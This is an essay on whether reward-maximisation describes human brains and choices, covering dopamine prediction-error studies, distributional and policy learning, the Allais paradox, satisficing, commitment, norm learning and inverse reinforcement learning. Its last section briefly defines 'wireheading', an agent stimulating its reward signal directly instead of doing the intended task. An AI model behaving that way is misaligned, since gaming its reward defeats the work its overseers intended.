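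Brain scans suggest that people have a similar error signal. In *Dissociable Reward and Timing Signals in Human Midbrain and Ventral Striatum*, volunteers learned that a cue predicted a reward, and the experimenters varied how predictable the reward's timing was. Activity in the midbrain matched the temporal-difference error. Activity in the ventral striatum, which receives dopamine from the midbrain, instead reflected how accurately the volunteers predicted the timing. So regions that receive dopamine may represent something other than the midbrain's error signal.

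### A common scale of value

A single error covering both juice and apple requires measuring them on the same scale. Economists traditionally say only that people choose as if they were maximising a value. Haas explains that neuroeconomists claim the brain actually assigns each option a subjective value, a "common currency" for comparing very different options.

Researchers usually ask volunteers to choose between offers, infer the value of each offer from their choices, and look for brain activity that tracks those values. Suppose a volunteer is equally willing to do an easy memory task for $2 or a hard one for $3. The extra effort lowers the value of the harder offer by $1 for her, so the researchers look for activity that represents the two offers as equally valuable. Haas reports that demanding tasks systematically reduce the value of larger offers, and that general-purpose valuation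 mechanisms in the brain represent how much mental effort lowers an offer's value.

These results support a common scale for money and effort in experiments where people have to trade one for the other, but they don't show that every choice uses such a scale. Activity that tracks value may also reflect attention, because people pay more attention to things they have learned to associate with reward. If a brain region is more active when a volunteer sees a better offer, it might be computing the offer's value or directing her attention to it. Experimenters need to vary value and attention separately to tell which.

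### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In the rat example, each cue has one value, which settles at the average reward that follows it. In distributional reinforcement learning, different units learn different values for the same cue. One unit might learn faster from good surprises than from bad ones, so its prediction settles above the average. Another might do the opposite and settle below it.

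Suppose a cue is followed half the time by a reward of 10 and half the time by nothing. If a unit has a learning rate of a for positive errors and b for negative ones, its prediction V settles where the two kinds of correction balance:

a(10 − V) = bV, so V = 10a/(a + b)

A unit with equal rates predicts 5. An optimistic unit, with a three times as large as b, predicts 7.5, and a pessimistic unit, with b three times as large as a, predicts 2.5. A reward of 6 then produces errors of 1, −1.5 and 3.5 respectively, because it is lower than the optimistic unit's prediction and higher than the other two. Together, the units represent the range of possible rewards as well as the average.

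According to *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, this model explains the responses of dopamine neurons in rodents better than the classic model. The paper finds similar diversity in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, part of the frontal cortex. These neurons' predictions varied with how strongly each neuron responded to positive and negative errors. The neurons also differed in how fast they learned from each kind of error, as the model requires.

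*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* fits such a model to recordings from dopamine neurons that connect to different parts of the striatum. Simulated agents based on two of these groups predicted rewards more accurately than an agent based on all the neurons together. Agents based on two other groups consistently underestimated rewards, so they would produce a positive error even when a reward was fully predictable.

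These findings are evidence against a single error signal that is the same everywhere, but not against a single scale of reward, because all the units predict the same quantity. Similarly, an investor who considers the best and worst cases as well as the average is still thinking about one sum of money.

### Errors about particular features

The monkeys' task was simple, and dopamine neurons have responded less uniformly in richer tasks. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes how Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded these neurons in mice in a virtual maze. Towers appeared on the left and right of a corridor, and the mice earned a reward by turning towards the side with more towers. As the mice ran down the corridor, some neurons responded to the towers, and others to the mouse's position or the direction of its view. But after the mouse chose a side, most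 of the neurons responded to the reward in much the same way.

Nathaniel Daw, one of Engelhard's collaborators, had expected the classic theory to explain these data. It did not, so he, Ilana Witten and their colleagues proposed that each neuron computes an error for the features of the situation that it receives information about. Suppose a new tower raises the predicted reward by 2 and a change in the mouse's direction of view lowers it by 0.5. A neuron that receives information about towers then signals an error of 2, and one that receives information about direction signals −0.5. The total is 1.5, the error that the classic theory assigns to every neuron. When the reward arrives, the neurons each receive a share of it, so they respond alike.

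A tower on the side that is already ahead makes the mouse more likely to choose correctly, while a tower on the other side makes it less likely. If neurons that respond to towers are signalling errors, the model also predicts that they will respond more strongly to the first kind of tower, and the researchers found that they did. But Joshua Dudman, who studies dopamine at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that the model matches only the general pattern of the data, not the exact numbers.

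*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) cites this work as evidence that reward is not a scalar. However, the errors in Daw and Witten's model add up to a scalar error, so the model describes how a single number might be spread across many neurons.

Other dopamine signals do not seem to be parts of a reward error. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports that, in mice, dopamine in the ventral striatum signalled errors in predicted reward, while dopamine in the posterior striatum responded to novelty and may direct attention. According to The Transmitter, other researchers have found that dopamine there helps mice avoid threats and does not respond to reward. In songbirds, dopamine signals errors in the bird's own singing.

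The dopamine system as a whole does not carry one signal, although the part that reaches the ventral striatum may come close. Recent assessments differ mainly in emphasis. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* contrasts the varied activity that accompanies movement with a brief, sharp error response that is similar across neurons. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) discusses what animals learn through dopamine besides value. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) argues that the new findings complicate the prediction-error theory without overturning it, but that a purely scalar version appears inadequate.

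### Signals from inside the body

Before dopamine neurons can signal an error about food or drink, the brain needs information about what the animal has consumed. In mice, separate pathways in the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain, detect fat and sugar, and each can teach the animal to seek out the nutrient it detects. Mice can also learn to prefer one drink to another purely because it rehydrates them better, but not if experimenters silence dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area after the mice drink. Different neurons in the dopamine system track different stages of eating and drinking, over seconds to tens of minutes.

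*The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (Weber, Yee and colleagues, 2025) proposes that biological rewards are largely unconscious and depend on the body's internal state and the animal's goals. Hamidi and Deacon cite the paper for the claim that several independent pathways carry reward signals from the body to the dopamine system, which they treat as further evidence against scalar reward.

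But separate inputs can still feed a single total. The rehydration experiment is compatible with this, because the delayed benefit of a drink also seems to work through dopamine. The neurons that track separate stages are harder to reconcile with a single total, since they suggest that the brain has not yet combined everything into one number when the signals reach the midbrain. It may do so later or not at all. Hamidi and Deacon themselves accept that having many drives does not refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula could combine the drives into one reward.

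### Does dopamine help animals find causes?

In 2022, Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals look back for the causes of important events, such as rewards, and that dopamine marks these events as worth explaining rather than signalling errors in predicted reward. Predicting reward depends on the chance of food after a bell, while looking back for a cause depends on the chance that a bell came before the food. These can be very different. If food follows every bell but three-quarters of meals come without one, the first is 100% and the second is only 25%.

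The Transmitter reports that researchers compared their causal theory with the classic theory in 11 tests, and that the causal theory predicted dopamine release better in every one. In one test, mice repeatedly received sugar without warning, and their dopamine release grew with repetition. The causal theory predicts this growth, whereas the classic theory predicts that release should shrink.

Defenders of the error theory replied that the tests refuted only one version of it. Joseph Paton, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that his group had examined the same tests and could explain most of the results with other versions. Namboodiri accepted the point but objected that the theory becomes too easy to defend if researchers can choose a different version for each experiment.

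In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the dispute with a new experiment. Mice first learned that an odour predicted water 75% of the time. One group then received extra water without warning, while another received the same extra water after a different odour. In both groups the original odour still predicted water 75% of the time, but the chance of water on trials without it rose from 0 to 50%. The difference between these probabilities, a standard measure of how much a cue matters, therefore fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups. Looking backwards from the water doesn't distinguish the groups either, because half of the water now came after the original odour in both.

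The groups nevertheless behaved differently. Mice that received extra water without warning licked less in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell over the sessions. Mice that smelled another odour before the extra water kept licking as before, and their dopamine response fell less. Qian and colleagues conclude that the results contradict the causal theory.

In the temporal-difference formula, the error when an odour appears is γV(odour) − V(waiting). Giving extra water without warning raises V(waiting), which lowers the error. If V(odour) is 7.5 and γ is 1, raising V(waiting) from 0 to 3 lowers the error from 7.5 to 4.5. This explanation works only if the model divides up the waiting period in the right way. If the model assumes that the mouse times every trial perfectly, it wrongly predicts a similar drop in both groups. *What dopamine teaches depends on what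 the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the experiment, says that dopamine tracks errors that depend on what the animal believes is happening and when.

That may sound like the flexibility that Namboodiri complained about. Qian and colleagues partly address this complaint. They also trained neural networks by temporal-difference learning without specifying how to divide up the task, and the networks developed representations similar to those in their best model. This makes it less likely that they simply chose a description to fit the data, though it doesn't show that a mouse's brain uses the same one.

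Dopamine also often rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward, even though a fully predicted approach should produce no prediction error. In *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call the original prediction-error theory "probably too simple". They list these ramps among its main problems, along with dopamine's responses to sights and movements and its influence on choices. They still think an extended version of the theory can explain much of the evidence.

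### Choosing without values

The error theory assumes that the brain predicts values. But an animal could learn what to do without predicting how good anything is. Suppose a rat gets ten pellets for pressing the left lever and five for pressing the right. A rat that learns values stores something like 10 and 5, while one that learns a policy directly may store only a strong tendency to press the left lever, which doesn't indicate how good either lever is.

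Dudman and his colleague Luke Coddington have proposed a theory of this kind, in which mice adjust their policy directly and dopamine controls how fast they learn. They point out that dopamine neurons usually keep responding to a reward after an animal has learned to expect it. The classic theory predicts no response, while theirs predicts a smaller one, because an animal should make smaller adjustments as it approaches a good policy. Dudman compares this to steering a boat, where a large correction near the end would overshoot. Pessimistic neurons could also produce the lasting response, as the distributional model shows, so it is not decisive evidence for their theory. Paton suggests that the brain may learn policies directly in some regions and values in others.

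Our ability to make unfamiliar choices does not prove that the brain assigns a value to each option. A person who has never had to choose between a concert ticket and a meal can usually do so without practice. Having a value for each would make this easy, but she might instead compare them directly, perhaps by noticing that she is hungry and that the concert ends late, without working out how good either is by itself. Her choices could be perfectly consistent either way. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that a utility function can represent any sufficiently consistent choices, but it does not imply that the brain computes that function.

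Even if the brain learns policies without values, reward could still have shaped them, as praise shaped the man's habit of washing his hands.

### A single teaching signal is not a single goal

Even if dopamine carried exactly one number, this would be evidence for a scalar teaching signal, which a learner uses to adjust its behaviour. It would not yet be evidence for a scalar goal, which is a fixed reward that the learner is trying to maximise.

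No fixed reward expresses the goal of the café owner who limits expected noise, but she can still learn from a single number each evening if the penalty for noise changes as she learns. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that animals may have goals of this kind, such as gathering food while keeping the risk of death below a limit. An animal with such a goal might learn from an ordinary dopamine prediction error whose reward term changes with the danger, in which case recording only the error would not reveal the limit.

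Many different dopamine errors can still serve one overall prediction of reward, as they do in Daw and Witten's model. But Niv notes that learning to act towards a specific goal may be relatively independent of dopamine, and that dopamine errors are more important for habits. For example, a person who hears that a café has closed can change her plans immediately, without going there and being disappointed. A complete theory of dopamine errors might therefore explain why she usually walks to the café, but not why she stays at home after hearing the news.

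### Several selves

The brain might also contain several reward-seekers instead of one. Hamidi and Deacon report that Dulberg and colleagues tested this idea in simulations and found that, in complex, changing environments, agents made of several competing "selves" did better than agents with a single scalar reward.

*Reward Bases* uses a related model to show one way in which separate systems can help. A simulated agent explores a grid of 36 squares containing three objects. It learns a separate value function for each object, using a reward of 5 for that object and −0.1 for every other square. Suppose that one step has a value of 4 for food and 1 for water, and another has a value of 1 for food and 3 for water. A hungry agent can put all the weight on food and take the first step. If it becomes thirsty, it can shift the weight to water and immediately take the second. An agent that has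 learned only a combined value has to learn again, which is close to the problem that Schultz and colleagues foresaw for a thirsty animal with a single error signal.

Simulations like these show that a design can work and under what conditions. They can also refute the claim that only a single system could produce some behaviour. But they can't show that brains use the design, because evolution may have found another solution. The result also depends on which single system is used for comparison, since one that had more practice, or whose inputs included hunger and thirst, might do as well. To learn about brains, researchers need to find a prediction on which the two designs differ and test it on animals. For example, they could test whether a change in thirst alters an animal's choices before it has had any chance to relearn.

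Even if the brain contains several selves, a single reward may still describe the whole person, depending on how the selves settle their disagreements. If the brain multiplies each self's reward by a fixed weight and chooses the action with the highest expected total, the person is still maximising one combined reward. But if three selves decide by majority vote, the person's preferences can be circular. For example, the first self might prefer coffee, then tea, then cocoa; the second tea, then cocoa, then coffee; and the third cocoa, then coffee, then tea. Coffee then beats tea, tea beats cocoa, and cocoa beats coffee, each by two votes to one. No reward can express these circular preferences, even though each self's own preferences are consistent and a reward could express them.

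## Do people choose as if they were maximising reward?

People could maximise a reward even if the brain has no single signal for it, just as a cyclist can take the fastest line through a bend without calculating it. So their choices are separate evidence about the descriptive claim. Psychologists often study these choices in simple games for points, where they know exactly what each choice earned.

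### A game with four keys

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a game of this kind that 862 people played online. On each turn, the player pressed one of four keys to choose a picture and received between 1 and 100 points. The points on offer drifted at random over a round of 150 turns, so the best picture at the start might not be the best at the end. The players made 617,871 choices in all.

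In the standard model, a player keeps a running estimate of each picture's reward and corrects it by a fraction of the prediction error, like the rat that learns what a sound predicts. In the best version Eckstein and colleagues found, the estimates for unchosen pictures also fade, and the player has some tendency to repeat or avoid her last choice.

They then replaced parts of this model with neural networks, which can learn almost any rule from data, and kept the rest readable. They trained each model to imitate people, not to win points, and tested it on players whose choices were not in its training data.

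| Model | What it can use | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | One running estimate per picture, with a fixed updating rule | 60.6% |
| Flexible rule | The same estimates, with any updating rule | 60.8% |
| Context | The estimates for the other pictures as well | 65.4% |
| Memory | Separate memories of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything in the player's past | 68.3% |

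A random guess would be right 25% of the time. Allowing any updating rule made almost no difference, and the rule that the network learned was close to the standard one. The problem is that the running estimate discards most of what happened. With memory added, the model did as well as the unrestricted network. Part of this memory tracked the last few rewards, and part tracked how high rewards had been over a long period.

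Suppose the standard model starts with an estimate of 50 points for a picture and corrects half of each error. If the picture gives 80 points and then 60, the estimate ends at 62.5. If it gives 40 and then 60, the estimate ends at 52.5. The model is therefore more likely to repeat the choice after the fall than after the rise. People did the opposite, as if they expected a rise to continue. They also stayed with one key for longer than the flexible-rule model did, 6.9 turns on average against 4.5, and more often tried all four keys in turn.

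These results are strong evidence against models in which a learner remembers only a running estimate of reward for each option, but they don't show whether the players were trying to get points. A player who remembers whole runs of rewards can want a high score as much as one who keeps four estimates. The players did score well, about two-thirds of the way from the score for choosing at random to the score for always choosing the best picture, which nobody could manage. However, they were paid £12 an hour whatever they scored, so some of them may have cared as much about relieving boredom as about points.

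Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to all the players, so a flexible network may predict better partly because it picks up differences between them. Their checks showed that this can't be the whole explanation.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reaches a more radical conclusion about a four-key game with the same range of points. In its simplified model, the latest reward replaces the old estimate for the chosen picture, so a player who expected 50 and got 70 now expects 70. The estimates for the other pictures drift towards an average of recent rewards. If this is right, only the latest reward makes a player more likely to repeat her choice. Earlier rewards make her more likely to switch, because they make the alternatives look better.

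### Habits that resemble reward learning

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, questions whether people learn values in such tasks at all. She reanalysed seven data sets with 594 participants. In most of the data sets, people had to learn which of three keys was correct for each of two to six pictures, and they saw "correct" or "incorrect" after each press.

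A person who learns from prediction errors should become less likely to press a key each time it turns out to be wrong. People did avoid their earlier mistakes when they had only a few pictures to learn. But in four of the five data sets where people had to learn six pictures, their wrong answers showed no sign that they had learned to do this.

Collins found that a combination of two processes explained this best. One is a short-term memory that takes account of mistakes but holds little and forgets quickly. The other is a habit that makes the person more likely to repeat whichever key they pressed for a picture, right or wrong. The habit is useless on its own, because it would strengthen wrong choices as readily as right ones. But if memory leads the person to press the right key more often than the others, the habit strengthens that choice most. In Collins's simulations, the resulting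 behaviour resembled that of an agent that learns from reward.

A reward-learning model can therefore fit people's choices fairly well even if they did not learn that way. The players may still have wanted to be correct, since the two processes together usually produced correct choices.

### The Allais choices

Experiments on learning can't settle whether people's preferences fit any reward, because a person may choose badly only because they haven't yet learned the odds. The economist Maurice Allais devised two questions that state the odds in full. *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior* (Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues, 2015) gives them with the original amounts. The first is a choice between A and B, and the second is between C and D. We can picture each option as a lottery with 100 tickets.

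| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A in the first question and D in the second. To see whether a utility function could produce both choices, let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of x. A person who prefers A to B must have

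1 > 0.89 + 0.10x, so x < 1.1

and a person who prefers D to C must have

0.10x > 0.11, so x > 1.1

No number is both below and above 1.1, so no utility function for money fits both choices. The table shows why these choices violate the independence axiom. Within each question, the two options pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, so those tickets should not affect the choice. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D.

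Attitude to risk doesn't matter here, because a cautious person can choose A and C, and a bold one can choose B and D. The average payouts don't matter either, although B's is higher than A's, at $1.39 million.

Shikishima and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 43.6% of American students and 33.9% of a representative Dutch sample chose A and D. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of these choices. If people were equally likely to slip on either question, the opposite violation, B with C, would be about as common, but only 6.8% of the American students made it. Answers can be unstable, though. When Shikishima and colleagues retested 174 of their 1,199 Japanese adult participants four months later, only about two-thirds gave the same pair of answers. The millions were also imaginary, so people might choose differently with real money.

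### Saving the best for last

The usual return adds up rewards and counts later ones for less, so it favours getting good things early. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) found that people often stop being impatient when they think of their options as sequences. The value of a sequence also differed from the sum of the values of its parts.

They asked people about dinners at a French and a Greek restaurant, among other things. Suppose a woman prefers the French restaurant. If it is her only dinner out, she would rather go this month than next. If she is going to both restaurants, she wants to save the French one for last. Let F and G be the values of the two dinners, and let β be the weight of next month's dinner compared with this month's. Her first preference requires

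F > βF, so β < 1

and her second requires

G + βF > F + βG, so β(F − G) > F − G, and β > 1

So no fixed values and discount can produce both preferences. The same thing happens with money. In an earlier survey by Loewenstein and a colleague, 83% of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Both salaries pay the same total, but the falling one pays more of it in the early years, when a worker could save the extra money.

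*Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* describes a smaller effect of the same type. Few people would wait 50 weeks for $400 when they could have $300 today. If both options also include $350 in four weeks, slightly more people are willing to wait. If people chose by adding up the value of each payment, the $350 would not affect their choice.

Unlike the Allais choices, the restaurant preferences are easy to fit with a reward that depends on the woman's memory of where she last ate. Suppose the French dinner is worth 10, the Greek dinner is worth 6, β is 0.9, and she gets a bonus of 2 for any restaurant dinner that is better than the last one. Greek then French is worth 6 + (0.9 × 12) = 16.8, and French then Greek is worth 10 + (0.9 × 6) = 15.4, so she saves the French dinner for last. A single French dinner earns no bonus, so it is still worth more this month than later.

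### Looking for something good enough

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people often "satisfice", meaning that they search until they find something good enough rather than looking for the best option. For example, a woman looking for a flat might score each one out of 10 and take the first that scores at least 7.

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that searching takes effort. Suppose every score from 1 to 10 is equally likely, flats stay available, and each viewing costs the equivalent of 0.8 points. If the best flat so far scores 6, one more viewing improves on it by an average of

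(1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/10 = 1

which is more than the viewing costs. If the best so far scores 7, the average improvement is only

(1 + 2 + 3)/10 = 0.6

and a maximiser stops. She takes exactly the same flats as the satisficer.

We can tell a maximiser from a satisficer by changing the market. If every flat improves by 2 points, the maximiser will hold out for a 9, but a satisficer who still wants a 7 will take the first one she sees. The difference may not last because, as Simon allowed, people can raise their standards when good options are easy to find. The maximiser also needs to know the range of flats and the cost of a viewing. Someone new to a city doesn't know these, but she can still decide that a 7 would do.

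### Self-interest, sympathy and commitment

The economist Amartya Sen criticised a different assumption, that people always pursue their own interest. His argument in *Rational Fools* (1977) depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment (Peter and Schmid, 2005, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*).

Suppose a man gives up his Saturday to help a neighbour move house. He acts from self-interest if he expects help in return. He acts from sympathy if the neighbour's distress upsets him and relieving it makes him feel better. He acts from commitment if he helps because he thinks he should, even though he expects to be worse off after counting how helping makes him feel.

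Commitment refutes the view that people always choose what is best for themselves. But a reward in reinforcement learning need not measure anyone's welfare. It can be high for helping a neighbour, and the man who helps from commitment would then be maximising it. Sen's distinction is therefore a stronger objection to equating reward with a person's welfare than to the claim that people choose as if they were maximising reward.

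Sen also argued that a single preference ranking is too simple to describe a person who acts from commitment. He proposed "metarankings", which are rankings of rankings. The man might have one ranking based on his comfort, which puts staying at home first, and another based on his morals, which puts helping first. Even on a Saturday when he acts on the first, he may wish he always acted on the second, and a reward that fits what he does that day leaves out this wish.

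If the wish changes what he does, it is less plausible to call it an opinion about his goals and not itself a goal. Suppose he promises on Monday to help because he knows he will be tempted to stay at home on Saturday. A reward can represent this if it includes a penalty for breaking a promise, but that would not explain why he wanted to restrict his later choice. He may have one goal and expect to pursue it badly, or his goal on Monday may differ from his goal on Saturday.

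### Learning to tip

Sen's idea of commitment suggests that people can follow a social norm because they accept it, regardless of what they gain from it. Other theorists, such as the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, explain norms by preferences and expectations. In her account, a norm changes what people prefer, so following it becomes their best choice when they believe that others accept it too.

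*Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance* (Colombo, 2013) explains norm-following in terms of reward learning. Colombo imagines a visitor to a foreign country who does not know how much to tip. She eats at the same restaurant every night, and the waitress says goodbye either cheerfully or angrily. The waitress's reaction is a social reward, which the visitor weighs against the money. At first she works out what is likely to happen after each possible tip. After many meals she has a stored value for each amount and leaves the right tip without thinking.

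From this account, Colombo predicts that people can eventually follow a norm from habit, without thinking about anyone else's mind. By contrast, if following a norm always depended on what we think others expect, people would have to keep track of those expectations. Colombo presents his account as a hypothesis about how the brain works, and does not try to show that following norms is rational. He accepts that people could learn immoral norms in the same way.

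Suppose that on her last night the visitor leaves a tip under her plate after the waitress has gone home, so she will get no smile for it. She might tip out of habit, to avoid guilt, or because she is committed to paying people fairly. We could learn more about her motive by watching her in a country where tips cause offence. Once she learns that they do, she may keep tipping for a while if it is a habit, but she should stop immediately if she tips out of respect for the staff.

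### Can a rational goal lead to irrational choices?

Bowling and colleagues reply briefly to evidence that people are irrational by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. A driver who takes a wrong turning may still want to get home as quickly as possible. Similarly, a person who chooses A and D in the Allais questions might have consistent preferences but misjudge which options serve them.

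Shikishima and colleagues' results give this reply limited support. They found that people whose choices were consistent with expected utility tended to have higher general intelligence, and that much of the association reflected shared genetic influences. But intelligent people can have unusual goals, and earlier research had found no robust link between the Allais choices and cognitive ability. Showing people the table of tickets would be more informative. If someone then changes one of their answers, they had probably made a mistake. If they understand the table and keep both answers, it is harder to argue that they really have some other, consistent preference.

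The reply also defends the modelling claim better than the descriptive claim. Bowling and colleagues say that their theorem presumes that all goals "can be rationally expressed", so people's mistakes don't refute it. But if people often choose badly by the standard of their own goals, they don't choose as reward maximisers would, even if they are trying to maximise reward.

### Adding guilt, approval and regret

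The other reply is that researchers have left something out of the reward. The flat hunter's reward includes effort, the visitor's includes approval, and a man who keeps a promise to his own disadvantage may be avoiding guilt.

We can explain the Allais choices in this way too. *Counterfactual Desirability* describes a common justification for them: it is worse to end up with nothing when one could have had a large prize for certain. Suppose $5 million has a utility of 1.5, and that winning nothing after turning down a certain million costs 5 in regret. Option B is then worth

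0.89 + (0.10 × 1.5) − (0.01 × 5) = 0.99

which is less than A's 1. Neither C nor D involves turning down a certain prize, so D is worth 0.15 and C is worth 0.11. The person now chooses A and D without violating any axiom, because getting nothing from B is a different outcome from getting nothing from D. The reward needs only a record of what was on offer, and she saw both offers.

Some evidence suggests that emotion plays a part. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* reports what we would expect if regret causes the usual choices, because the disease often blunts emotion. But the disease also affects much else, including judgment, so the result can't show that regret is the cause.

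It is reasonable to include regret or guilt in a reward if people feel them and act to avoid them, but not to add them only when a prediction fails. We could then say that the visitor wanted approval if she tips, or that she wanted to keep her money if she doesn't. A reward chosen afterwards can fit any behaviour, so people's choices can't be evidence that they choose as if they were maximising reward.

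### Why choices don't reveal the reward

In computer science, inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Several explanations fit the behaviour of the woman in the earlier example, who walks three steps to a café every morning.

| Explanation | Her rewards | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| She likes coffee | +10 for coffee, −1 for each step | She picks the best option |
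| She doesn't care | 0 for everything | Every option is equally good, and she happens to go |
| She dislikes coffee | −10 for coffee, +1 for each step | She picks the worst option |
| She has a habit | None that affects her choice | She does what she did yesterday |

More observations can rule out some explanations. If the café closes and she immediately stays at home, habit is unlikely. More observations can also distinguish some combinations of reward and discount factor. A patient woman with γ = 0.9 who values coffee at 10 will walk three steps for it, and so will an impatient woman with γ = 0.5 who values it at 20. If the café moves to six steps away, the walk is worth about 0.6 to the patient woman and −1.7 to the impatient one, so only the patient woman goes.

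Choices alone can't distinguish a woman who likes coffee and picks the best option from one who dislikes it and picks the worst. Reversing the sign of every reward turns the best option into the worst, so both women make the same choice in every situation. We dismiss the second explanation because people don't usually try to do badly, but that is an assumption about how people choose, and we can't get it from the choices themselves.

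The same problem arises when the answer isn't obvious. A man who smokes every day may value cigarettes more than his health, or he may value his health more but be bad at resisting temptation. His smoking fits both explanations. If he says he wants to stop and pays for a course to help him, the second explanation becomes more plausible, but only if we assume that what he says and pays for reflects his goals better than his smoking does.

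### Making the claim testable

Researchers can test the claim that people choose as if they were maximising reward, provided they say in advance what may count as reward. For example, if diners tip for approval, they should tip less when nobody can see them. If they tip to avoid guilt, they should also tip when unseen, and researchers would need separate evidence of guilt, such as how people say they felt after forgetting to tip. But a researcher who appeals to approval whenever somebody is watching and to guilt whenever nobody is could explain any tip, so tipping would not test her claim.

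The reward should also stay the same from one situation to the next. The numbers that explained the Allais choices by regret, for instance, make a further prediction. Suppose the organiser first checks whether the winning ticket is between 1 and 89, in which case the player gets nothing. If it isn't, the player chooses between a certain $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. A player who plans to take the million has the same overall odds as with C, and one who plans to gamble has the same odds as with D. But she would now be turning down a certain million, so the gamble is worth

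(10/11 × 1.5) − (1/11 × 5) = 0.91

which is less than 1. She should therefore take the million, though she chose D when the draw had only one stage. If she still gambles, these numbers are wrong.

Researchers must also specify what mistakes they expect people to make, or they can blame any failed prediction on people's poor planning. They should compare the reward model with models that don't use reward, as Collins did with habit, and test both on new choices. Otherwise, a reward model may seem successful only because nobody tested an alternative.

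Finally, they need to limit how much of the past the reward can depend on. No two moments in a person's life have exactly the same past, so a reward that depends on all of it could give each choice whatever number makes it come out best. The bonus for a better dinner depends only on the previous restaurant. If the woman goes to a Greek restaurant, then a French one, then a Greek one, the bonus can apply only to the French dinner. A few months of dinners would show whether she chooses as the bonus predicts.

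## What would count as reward for a human being?

A program that plays a video game can take its reward from the score. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that the natural world gives animals no such score. The taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace reaches the brain through the ordinary senses, and the brain has to work out how good it is. Reinforcement learning assumes that rewards come from outside, but living creatures have to generate them internally, a problem Juechems and Summerfield call "the reward paradox".

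One response is to draw the line between agent and environment inside the body. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the learning system as the agent and the rest of the animal as its "internal environment", which includes a critic that generates rewards, so all rewards are internal. Juechems and Summerfield reply that hunger might count as part of an agent's environment, but a committed vegetarian's moral convictions, which also make a hamburger worth less to her, are harder to place outside her. Moving the line also leaves open what the critic rewards.

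In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, de Font-Reaulx (2026) says that human reward has to meet two demands. People learn from reward, so it should be simple enough for the brain to produce without learning. People also try to obtain reward, so it should be something they value for its own sake. A single number meets both demands in a chess program, but in people, whatever meets one demand well tends to meet the other badly.

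### Signals shaped by evolution

The simplest answer is that human reward consists of the signals that food, sex and injury trigger without any learning, and that everything else, such as money, gets its value by predicting them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes such signals as stand-ins for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry that would otherwise have killed it.

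Natural selection favours reproduction, but reproduction isn't necessarily what animals find rewarding. Singh and colleagues define the best reward for an agent as the one that produces the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it for a lifetime in each of many environments. Fitness here is a score given to each of the resulting life histories.

They tried this with a simulated agent on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which the agent was not hungry added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and this one did best:

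| Agent's condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more reward per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst in this way. An agent with unlimited time could learn that water is useful from a reward for food alone, but it learns this sooner if thirst is penalised. When the penalty was too large, agents drank often and ate too little.

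Evolution could have given people rewards for things that tended to help their ancestors reproduce. Singh and colleagues think these include exploration and play. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews evidence that very young children in every culture studied seek bonds with adults and collaborate with them, and that novelty often motivates young children even when it brings no other benefit. A longer list of innate rewards makes it easier to explain why people do science or make friends.

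### The experience machine

Even with a longer list, this answer does not easily explain what people seem to care about. If reward is the signal itself, science and love are only ways of producing signals. De Font-Reaulx notes that philosophers have long made the same objection to psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately pursue only their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain. A mathematician may enjoy finishing a proof, but she also wants it to be correct. If she cared only about the signal, she would have no reason to mind a mistake that nobody ever noticed.

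The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A woman floating in its tank would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that we would not plug ourselves in, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. Researchers use the term "wireheading" for the corresponding behaviour in a reward-seeking agent, which stimulates its reward signal directly instead of doing what normally causes it. If people were trying to maximise the signal, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that triggered it. But de Font-Reaulx observes that we regard behaviour like compulsive scrolling through bad news as a problem, and can resist it on reflection.

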